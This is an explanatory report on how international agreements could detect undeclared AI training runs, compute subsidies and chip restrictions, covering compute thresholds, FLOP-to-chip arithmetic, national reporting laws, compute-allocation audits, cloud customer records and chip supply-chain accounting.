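# Detecting undisclosed AI training runs, compute subsidies and chip restrictions under international agreements

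## What could be hidden, and what an agreement would have to reveal

Under an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), states would promise to limit some of their AI development, or at least to tell one another about it. Each would then want to know what the others had left out. A state, or a company on its territory, might train a powerful AI model without declaring it. A government might pay for computing power without telling its partners, or restrict the trade in AI chips without publishing the restriction. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments. As of December 2026, no binding international agreement appears to oblige states to declare training runs, so the literature on detecting them consists largely of proposals, technical estimates and comparisons with arms control.

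### Chips, training and FLOP

Modern AI models run on specialised chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. The best-known maker is the American company Nvidia, whose H100 chip, from 2022, is a common unit for measuring computing power. A stock of hardware counts as 1,000 H100-equivalents if it performs like 1,000 H100s, whatever chips it contains. Companies and governments install these chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings with the electricity, cooling and fast connections that let the chips work together on one job. People in the field call this computing power "compute".

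A model consists of billions of numbers called parameters. During training, the developer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly. A training run is the computation that sets or changes the parameters, including later training of an existing model. Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a customer's question. The same chips can do both, and a building used for training looks the same from the street as one used for inference.

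The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Total FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast the hardware works; the two relate as distance does to speed. The totals are enormous. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 x 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 x 10^24. (10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros.)

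Negotiators worry about what a model can do, and compute is only an indirect measure of that. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who do not speak for the UN, argues for counting compute anyway, because researchers cannot yet read a model's inner workings well enough for one party to prove its properties to another. Developers of the most capable models need huge quantities of chips, and the compute used to train such models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Chips take up space and draw power, inspectors can count them, and a supplier can refuse to deliver them, whereas anybody can copy data or an algorithm. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

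### A training run, a subsidy, a restriction

A training run can be hidden at a declared site or an undeclared one. At a declared site, the owner may report the data centre and its chips but describe the work there as inference, while some of the chips are training a model. If the site is undeclared, the other parties may not know that the data centre exists.

Public support for compute can be a construction grant, a cheap loan, electricity below the market price, or a state-owned data centre that rents out chips at a loss. The parties might want to know about this support because they have agreed to compete on equal terms. They might also want to know because funding is an early sign of computing capacity, since a government that pays for 50,000 chips presumably expects someone to receive them.

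Chip restrictions are mostly public, because exporters must know the rules to follow them. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese entities can rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But an official can also restrict purchases by privately telling a buyer not to order certain chips. In the same report, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity" of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that China may buy under licence, and attributed it to China's efforts to build its own chips. He did not allege a secret instruction, but an outsider could not tell from order figures alone whether buyers preferred domestic chips or had instructions to buy them.

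Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must already notify one another of many subsidies and trade restrictions, but there is no equivalent system for reporting training runs.

Nuclear inspectors check declarations for correctness and completeness, and a declaration in any of these cases can fail on either. Suppose a state declares three data centres with 8,000 chips each. The declaration is incorrect if one of them holds 12,000, and incomplete if the state also has a fourth data centre. An inspector can catch the wrong number by visiting the site and counting, but has no address for the fourth data centre. Similarly, an inspector can query the entry for a subsidy whose amount is understated, but an unreported subsidy programme looks the same in the declaration as one that doesn't exist.

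Most of the published work concentrates on facilities that are already monitored. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight proposals by purpose: keeping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They found that the proposals focus much more on the first purpose than on the other two. They also expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the quantities that matter get smaller. If that search fails, inspectors see only what each state has chosen to show them, however good their instruments are.

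An omission is a violation only if the agreement required the entry. If states must declare clusters of more than 1,000 chips, a state can leave out a cluster of 500 without breaking the agreement. So the parties have to agree on what must be declared before anyone can look for undeclared training.

### What exists in December 2026

The United States and China, whose companies make the most powerful models, have talked about AI occasionally for three years. According to Fudan University, their presidents agreed on a government dialogue in San Francisco in November 2023, and officials held a first round in Geneva in May 2024. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, but without a formal result. On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that a dialogue now existed and that the US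 had proposed a system of notices about AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

Trump and Xi confirmed both at a summit in Washington a few days later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the two governments' wording side by side. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange by November 2026. The Chinese State Council called it an AI dialogue and said the exchange would take place in November. Both governments committed to a channel for reporting incidents. Neither passage mentions training runs, chips or compute.

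Even a well-run incident channel would do little to reveal undeclared training, because it carries only what a government chooses to report when something has gone wrong. The channel may also not be run well. The Straits Times noted that in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told the newspaper that he saw the channel as an easily achievable confidence-building measure, and that the question was whether the two sides would use it well.

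The November exchange seems to have taken place during the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. In September, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the White House's date to refer to that meeting, and coverage of the summit mentions no separate session. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

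Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese summary of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

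Trump's own position is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported his remark that he and Xi both want regulations, but VOA quoted him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". The two presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

International activity outside the bilateral talks would not reveal a hidden training run. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* describes the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a yearly meeting for discussion. Its second session will be in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reported that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish a World Artificial Intelligence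 Cooperation Organization, headquartered in China and without the United States.

In the US, companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed an accord with the Trump administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the first deadlines as the end of December for an external auditor to monitor model safety and 31 January 2027 for an independent board committee. Like the domestic reporting laws, the accord involves one government and its own companies.

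The talks and forums above have produced no announced duty on states to declare training runs. It is hard to prove that no binding duty exists, and the texts most worth checking for one are the founding agreement of the new Shanghai organisation and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, whose declared subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The closest thing to a design for such a duty is an idea that, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, computer scientists are discussing. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the computing power would check for that notice before granting access. The board considers this technically feasible but does not address the politics. It also warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. A developer could file a false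 notice or none at all.

### Where four proposals draw the line

A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which an agreement or law requires a declaration, a licence or a halt. Koopmanschap and Barten collected four proposals from 2025 that give figures for it: *Building the Pause Button* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

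| | Al Ramiah | Scher | Miotti | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training runs above (FLOP) | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| Ban on later training of an existing model above (FLOP) | none | 10^23 | none | none |
| Ban on computing speed above (FLOP per second) | none | none | 10^19 | 10^20 |
| Licence or monitoring for training runs above (FLOP) | none | 10^22 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Licence for later training | none | none | for changes that increase capability | none |
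| Licence or monitoring for hardware above | none | 16 H100-equivalents | 10^17 FLOP per second | 10^18 FLOP per second |

Miotti and Aguirre would require a licence in the lower tier, while Scher and colleagues would require monitoring. The entries for Scher and colleagues' limits of 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP and their rule on 16 chips match their own text. The remaining entries follow Koopmanschap and Barten's reading of the proposals.

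The limits in the strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of 1,000, partly because of disagreement about how to act under uncertainty. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates halting the development of superintelligence, argue that nobody knows at what scale training produces dangerous abilities. They propose a low limit because they consider setting it too high far worse than setting it too low. Their ban would apply to new training at a scale that developers have already passed. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B each used four or five times as much compute as the limit would allow. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

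### From FLOP to chips and days

A threshold in FLOP means little to an inspector, who looks for buildings and chips. The conversion is short:

time in seconds = total FLOP / (number of chips x FLOP per second that each chip delivers)

An H100 has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Chips in a large training run never sustain that speed, because they spend some time waiting for data and for one another. At an assumed 40% of top speed, an H100 delivers 4 x 10^14 FLOP per second, and 10,000 of them deliver 4 x 10^18. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 2.5 x 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. The times for the other cases differ from this one by factors of ten.

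| Training run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

The compute threshold determines what inspectors must be able to find. A violator would need roughly 100,000 chips to exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP within a year, while 1,000 chips running for a month are enough to exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

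Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, 1,000 chips cost roughly $31 million, which many companies and universities could afford, and 100,000 chips cost roughly $3 billion. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect.

The same calculation explains why the figure of 16 chips is so small. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a cluster of that size poses little danger to the ban on its own. But it could reach the 10^22 FLOP monitoring threshold in 18 days, so the lower tier relies on something other than cluster size.

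Running at top speed, 10,000 H100s would reach Miotti's limit on computing speed of 10^19 FLOP per second, and 100,000 would reach Aguirre's limit of 10^20. Hardware held to 10^19 FLOP per second, and working at 40% of that, would need eight years for a run of 10^27 FLOP, so in practice Miotti's speed limit would constrain training long before the limit on total training compute did.

These figures are accurate to within about a factor of two. If the chips ran at 30% of their top speed instead of 40%, each duration in the table would be a third longer. An H100 runs about twice as fast in the less precise 8-bit format, so if an agreement counted FLOP without specifying the number format, parties could dispute whether a run had exceeded the threshold. Newer chips do more computation each, so chips have to be counted in H100-equivalents.

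### Why the same FLOP yields more capable models

The table uses FLOP as a proxy for what a model can do, but the proxy gets less accurate over time. Developers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so a run of a given size produces a more capable model each year. Scher and colleagues write that by the time their proposed agreement came into effect, a model trained at its 10^24 FLOP limit would be more capable than one trained at that scale today, and "potentially much more".

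Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take about 10^25 in two years and 1.2 x 10^24 in four. Over those four years, the hardware needed would fall from 10,000 H100s running for 290 days to 1,000 running for 36. If the parties leave the threshold where it was, the dangerous run becomes legal and nobody has to declare it. If they lower it to keep up, they have to look for facilities a tenth of the size, which could fit in far more buildings.

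Koopmanschap and Barten add that even a fixed threshold becomes harder to police over time. As chips improve, the same amount of compute fits into smaller sites, and as developers learn to train over slow connections, they can spread it over several sites.

Scher and colleagues propose restricting research into better training methods to slow the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. These restrictions create another verification problem, because such research needs far less hardware than a large training run. The proposal relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. If one party discovers a much more efficient method and keeps it secret, the others will not know that the threshold has become too high.

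Later training on top of an existing model also weakens the link between counted computation and capability. The first developer has already used 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, possibly in another country and before the agreement, and may have published the parameters for anyone to download. Whoever starts from that model only has to do the additional training. A rule that counts only new computation would treat this as a small run, even when the resulting system is considerably more capable, but adding the original total would cover every company that slightly adjusts a large model. The proposals address this in two ways, with Scher's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP and Miotti's licence for changes that increase capability. The licence is closer to what people fear, but it requires someone to measure capability before and after the change, and negotiators favour FLOP precisely because it avoids that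 measurement.

A threshold on training compute also does not cover the compute used for inference. Reasoning models tend to do better on hard problems the longer they work before answering, so two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ considerably in what they achieve, depending on how much compute their owners use for each answer.

Inference also happens during training. In reinforcement learning, a common form of later training, the model produces many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the parameters towards the better ones. Producing the attempts ordinarily counts as inference, and it can take up much of the computing time. Scher and colleagues want the monitoring of chips to start by determining whether they are doing inference or training, but this workload is both. An agreement would have to settle whether the operations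 used to produce attempts count towards the total. Limits on computing speed, as Miotti and Aguirre propose, are less exposed to this problem because they apply to a fast cluster whichever job it runs.

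## Duties to report training runs and compute use

A reporting duty has to specify who reports, what triggers the report, when it is due, who receives it and what the penalty is for not reporting. Existing laws specify these things for companies, but the recipient is nearly always the company's own government. Another state learns of a training run only if that government publishes the report or shares it.

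Finding what a company left out of its report requires a second record to compare it with. Suppose a company reports two training runs in a year, of 2 x 10^25 and 4 x 10^25 FLOP. At 40% of its top speed, an H100 performs about 1.44 x 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so the two runs account for roughly 42 million chip-hours. If the cloud company that rents out the chips separately reports supplying 70 million, the unexplained 28 million would be enough for a third run of 4 x 10^25 FLOP. The gap doesn't prove a violation, because those hours might have been spent serving customers or on failed experiments, but the company can be asked to account for them. The comparison only works if the second record covers the same chips and comes from someone who would not repeat the first omission.

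### What the laws require

The table compares four laws with a US federal order that is no longer in force.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main triggers for a report | Model used only inside the company | What another state can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Training above 10^25 FLOP | Largely exempt | A published list of models |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Release of a model trained above 10^26 FLOP; serious incidents; risk assessments of internal use | Large developers send risk summaries | Published safety frameworks and release reports |
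| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Published safety frameworks |
| China's generative AI measures | In force | Launch of a service to the public | Exempt | A published list of registered services |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Planned or current training above 10^26 FLOP; very large clusters | Covered | Nothing |

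The EU's duty comes closest to what an international agreement would need. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its training passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, developers allocate compute in advance and so can know before training ends whether they will pass the threshold. The recitals also count compute used to generate synthetic training data towards the total. On that reading, a model's attempts during reinforcement learning would probably count too.

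Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a model off the EU market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also apply the stricter rules to a model that nobody has notified it about, but only once it becomes aware of the model, and the AI Act does not require cloud companies to report their customers' training runs.

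The recitals also exempt a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Whether this covers an unreleased model that helps develop the next commercial one is debatable. Other governments can read the Commission's public list. Article 78 also allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement, which is the closest these laws come to an international channel.

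California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher and does not require anyone to announce a training run. Developers must publish a report when they release a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. The state may therefore learn of an unreleased model from these summaries, but they need not state its compute. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

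California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A company that wanted to hide such a run could treat the fine as a minor expense, though the publicity might hurt it more. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's text, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

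In China, a company's duty to report depends on whether it offers a generative AI service to the public on the mainland, the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. Some providers must file documents and pass a security assessment before launch, and regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a service. These inspection powers go further than California's. But a company that trains a large model and never offers it to the public does not have to file anything, and releasing a model's parameters for download may not clearly count as offering a public service. A newer Chinese framework asks developers to check safety during training, but Zhao describes it as guidance.

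### The American order that covered training and clusters

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about current and planned training above 10^26 FLOP, whether or not they meant to release the model. It also required anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster capable of 10^20 FLOP per second to report its location and total capacity. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) places the order among several government moves towards a threshold on training compute.

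Officials could have used both reports to compare training runs with hardware. If a company had reported a cluster of 100,000 H100s but no training, they could have asked how it was using the chips. The two thresholds did not match, though, because a cluster of 50,000 H100s would have stayed below the cluster threshold but could still have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would turn these duties into a quarterly report. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no federal duty to report training runs appears to have replaced it.

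Bills in Congress would fill part of the gap. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, under which developers would send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would also cover some models that a company never releases. The provisions described in the paper concern risks and incidents, so a company could comply with them without disclosing the size of a training run.

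ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from an American advocacy group, would have developers report confidentially every quarter on how far they have automated their own research. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a federal law that requires a risk assessment before each new training run, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). This would at least create a dated record of each run. In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model from November to January, while smaller research continued. An outsider would need to know how the company used its chips during the delay to confirm such a statement.

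### Logging every job on every chip

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes a scheme that would create that record. The scheme aims to slow AI development by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable. A company that claims to have moved its compute must be able to prove it, so the scheme requires disclosure before it sets any limit.

First, the company logs every workload, recording the number of GPU-hours (one AI chip working for one hour), the type of chip, the time and the user. For inference, it also records the model and the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. For customers' requests, it records whether the output is used for training. The log includes transcripts unless the company has agreed to keep none of the customer's data. For research jobs, the company logs the code and datasets,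 with links to any jobs or AI agents that they started.

The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. It then sorts the jobs into categories, partly with AI and partly by hand. The "capabilities" category covers any work that makes models more capable, even if it also improves safety. The company also estimates how much of its hardware was idle.

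The third step is a public report, perhaps every two weeks, on the share of compute that went to each purpose. It would also include the method, an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. Dean and Larsen give invented shares as an example, for a company before and after it shifts its compute.

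| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 1% in the second column is their capabilities total of 20% minus the 19% for research. The capabilities total in the first column is 66%.

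These shares would not show whether a company had passed a compute threshold, because a developer with 10,000 chips and one with a million could publish the same percentages. To calculate the FLOP used in one training run, an inspector would need the log itself. The proposed format has no field for the model in research entries, so the inspector would have to follow the links from job to job and add up the hours.

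Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says the auditor must confirm both that the visible chips did what the company claims and that there is no hidden compute. Nuclear inspectors make the same distinction between correctness and completeness. The log helps mostly with the first task, because a chip that the company never connected to the logging system leaves no entry.

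The audit also needs a firm standard, whether or not the auditor is independent. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* compares a similar arrangement with Sarbanes-Oxley, the American law on companies' financial controls, and warns that auditors' judgements of adequacy tend to become box-ticking unless the law sets a minimum standard.

### How large a 6% error is

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even in that case, assuming that companies adopt the measures and that these hold up against deliberate deception. The weaknesses that worry them most include compute obtained outside the company and capabilities work classified as something else. In their blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are not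 very confident in any particular detail. The 6% figure is best read as a design target, since nobody has yet tested the scheme on a company that was trying to defeat it.

An error of 6% would be very good for checking a slowdown. If a company is supposed to cut capabilities work from 66% of its compute to 20%, it couldn't hide a failure to do so within that margin. But 6% is far too coarse for finding one undeclared training run. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 at very roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If the 6% refers to total compute, it would amount to 72,000 H100s at a company of that size. Those chips could perform about 3.5 x 10^25 FLOP in two weeks, more than three times the EU threshold, and about 9 x 10^26 in a year. A larger company could hide a larger run within the same percentage.

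The scope of a reporting duty also depends on what counts as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer to count too much rather than too little, and they treat activities that need little compute as negligible. Exempting those activities is sensible for a rule about compute, but it leaves out the low-compute research into better training methods that Scher and colleagues want to restrict.

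Unlike the laws in the first table, the log would show rapid growth in inference, which *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns could undermine rules based on training thresholds.

### Cloud companies and their customers

Many developers rent some of their chips from companies that record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, so they can bill for them. These companies can usually also tell large-scale training from inference without reading the customer's data, because training keeps many chips busy together for long periods with heavy traffic between them, while inference activity rises and falls with demand. They could therefore report each customer's name, the amount of compute used and the likely type of work.

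In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, much as banks do with new customers under "know your customer" rules, and report those training certain large models. It had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order that called for the reports on training. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that the department advised at the time that renting out computing capacity was not an export.

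The rule on rented chips that took effect on 19 November 2026 reverses much of that position for AI chips. Its purpose, according to the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026), is to stop the use of remote computing to get around existing chip restrictions. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 it is about 990 x 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of top speed, that many chips would take 38 days to perform 10^24 FLOP and about a year to perform 10^25.

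To show that they had no such knowledge, suppliers must obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the supplier must resolve this warning sign before shipping. A reporting duty could work the same way, so that failing to answer has immediate consequences even if nobody discovers what was being hidden. The licence requirement also applies when a company uses the remote access to train models for the restricted firms, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

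The rule leaves large gaps in information about training. It requires companies to keep customer records but not to report training runs. ChinaTalk notes that it currently excludes data centres inside the United States and compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, and that Chinese firms already get rented capacity through intermediaries. The records help the US government restrict China, but the rule gives China no information about American training. An agreement between the two countries would require each side's cloud companies to report to someone the other side trusts.

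Cloud records are also of little use when a developer owns its data centres. Accounts and contracts might partly replace them, but companies publish few of the relevant figures. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that when Anthropic filed its papers for a stock market listing in October 2026, it did not disclose what it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft individually, and had not filed its contracts to buy computing power from them. An outsider therefore cannot compare the cloud companies' sales with the developer's purchases. Even with these figures, spending would be only a rough guide to FLOP, because large customers negotiate their prices.

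### One run, twelve companies

Suppose twelve companies in four countries train one model together. Each contributes 8 x 10^24 FLOP, which takes about 2,600 H100s three months. Every country requires a report at 10^25 FLOP, but each company counts only its own contribution, so none of them files a report. The whole run totals 9.6 x 10^25 FLOP, nearly ten times the threshold. An auditor could visit all twelve companies and find each log correct and complete without detecting the combined run.

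Legal rules can partly solve the problem of split training runs. The AI Act's threshold applies to a model's cumulative training compute, so splitting the work among companies does not reduce the total. The same principle applies when one company continues training another's model. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn that unclear accounting rules leave loopholes. They propose seven principles meant to make the rules harder to game and counting consistent across companies and jurisdictions. If one country counts by model and another by company, they will get different totals for the same run.

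The November chip rule instead adds up hardware across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The rule can be applied without knowing which model the chips are training, but somebody has to know that the sites are linked. If each operator has a different customer, each may be unable to see the link on its own.

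Either kind of total can be calculated only by someone who has the figures for every contribution. In the example, four governments hold no reports, because each contribution was below the threshold. The parties could require reports at a much lower level than restrictions, as Scher and colleagues do with their monitoring tier. If reports were due from 10^23, all twelve companies would have to file, and a run of this size would need about 960 participants for each to stay below the threshold. An international registry could then match the reports by model, common ownership or data centre.

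Reports from honest partners would be easy to match if they all used the same identifier for the model. Dishonest partners could give it different names or file nothing, and the registry would again depend on cloud records held in four countries under four sets of confidentiality rules. Shared accounting would close the gap for companies that comply with the letter of their national laws, but it would do much less against a group that had agreed to lie. A larger group would, however, have more people who might talk and more records to keep consistent.

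### Burden, secrets and state projects

Lower reporting thresholds mean more reports. At the same assumed price of $2 an hour, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $140,000, and one of 10^22 about $14,000. Many universities and small companies spend that much, and few of them do anything that would worry a foreign government. The burden would be lighter if cloud companies filed short automatic reports from their billing systems and only the largest developers kept the full log. Organizations with their own chips would still have to report for themselves, and someone would have to review the reports.

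Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty, because the details that make a report easy to check are often the ones competitors want. In November 2026 the research group METR published a study of the pace of development at Anthropic, based on internal data and interviews. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot and that this made the study harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the reasons for Anthropic's speedup would be commercially harmful and could help others go faster.

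Fist and colleagues think such concerns are manageable. They argue that the leading companies in the US and China probably already know the general technical measures, and that the public interest in automated AI research outweighs the commercial interest in secrecy, although some breakthroughs should stay confidential. Their argument is reasonably convincing for hours and percentages, which reveal much less than code or data. It is weaker for the log, which includes datasets and links between jobs. A company might let its own government see this material in confidence but still refuse to show it to a rival state's inspectors.

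Government projects can fall outside company reporting. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and China's rules do not apply to a laboratory that offers nothing to the public. An international agreement could require the state itself to declare training runs, including those by its ministries. A ministry might still need to rent capacity or buy chips from companies, whose records could be used to check the declaration. But if the government also controls the cloud company and the chip supplier, those records would not be independent, and other states would have to compare the declaration with evidence gathered outside that government's control.

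## Accounting for chips from factory to data centre

Most countries buy their AI chips abroad, so foreign companies hold records of the chips each country received. A government may control its own cloud companies, but it can't easily alter the sales ledger of a supplier in California or the production records of a factory in Taiwan. Chip accounting compares these records with what each country declares. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this to be more reliable than looking for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites and partly because so few companies make the chips.

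### Few factories to watch

An AI chip consists of several components in one package. The logic chip does the calculating. Its patterns are so fine that factories print them with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes. TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the logic chip and supply it with data, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce them. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins logic and memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative at a comparable scale.

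Inspectors could check the companies' figures against one another. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified packaging and memory, rather than logic chips, as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025, so counting memory stacks may give a tighter upper limit on the number of finished chips than counting logic chips. If each chip needs six stacks, and the memory makers deliver 6 million to a packaging plant that reports 950,000 finished chips, 300,000 stacks are left over, enough for another 50,000 chips. Some will be spares or breakages, but inspectors can ask the plant to show them.

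China also makes its own AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The 2026 estimate means fewer than 40,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei for every million from Nvidia. But 40,000 could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a week, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too. A deal between only the United States and China would also depend on production records in Taiwan and South Korea.

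Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for the most advanced chips in the next few years. That becomes less certain if compute thresholds fall so far that simpler chips could reach them. Even then, a factory would be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

### The records one chip leaves

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a silicon disc with room for roughly 60 chips of the H100's size. The factory records how many wafers it processed, for which customer, and how many chips passed their tests. On 10,000 wafers, an error of five percentage points in the reported pass rate amounts to about 30,000 chips, so someone has to count the rejects and watch their destruction.

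Inspectors can track a chip individually once it has its memory and a serial number. The sale leaves an invoice, but it may not name the final owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Nvidia and other vendors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. The assembler has its own invoice and shipping papers. When the server crosses a border, customs officials on both sides record it, usually by value and type of goods rather than by serial number.

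The data centre then adds the chip to its equipment list, though weeks or months can pass before the chip is used. If the owner resells it, the sale creates another invoice, which perhaps only the buyer and seller see. When the chip wears out or becomes obsolete, a recycler may issue a certificate, which is weaker evidence than the chip itself.

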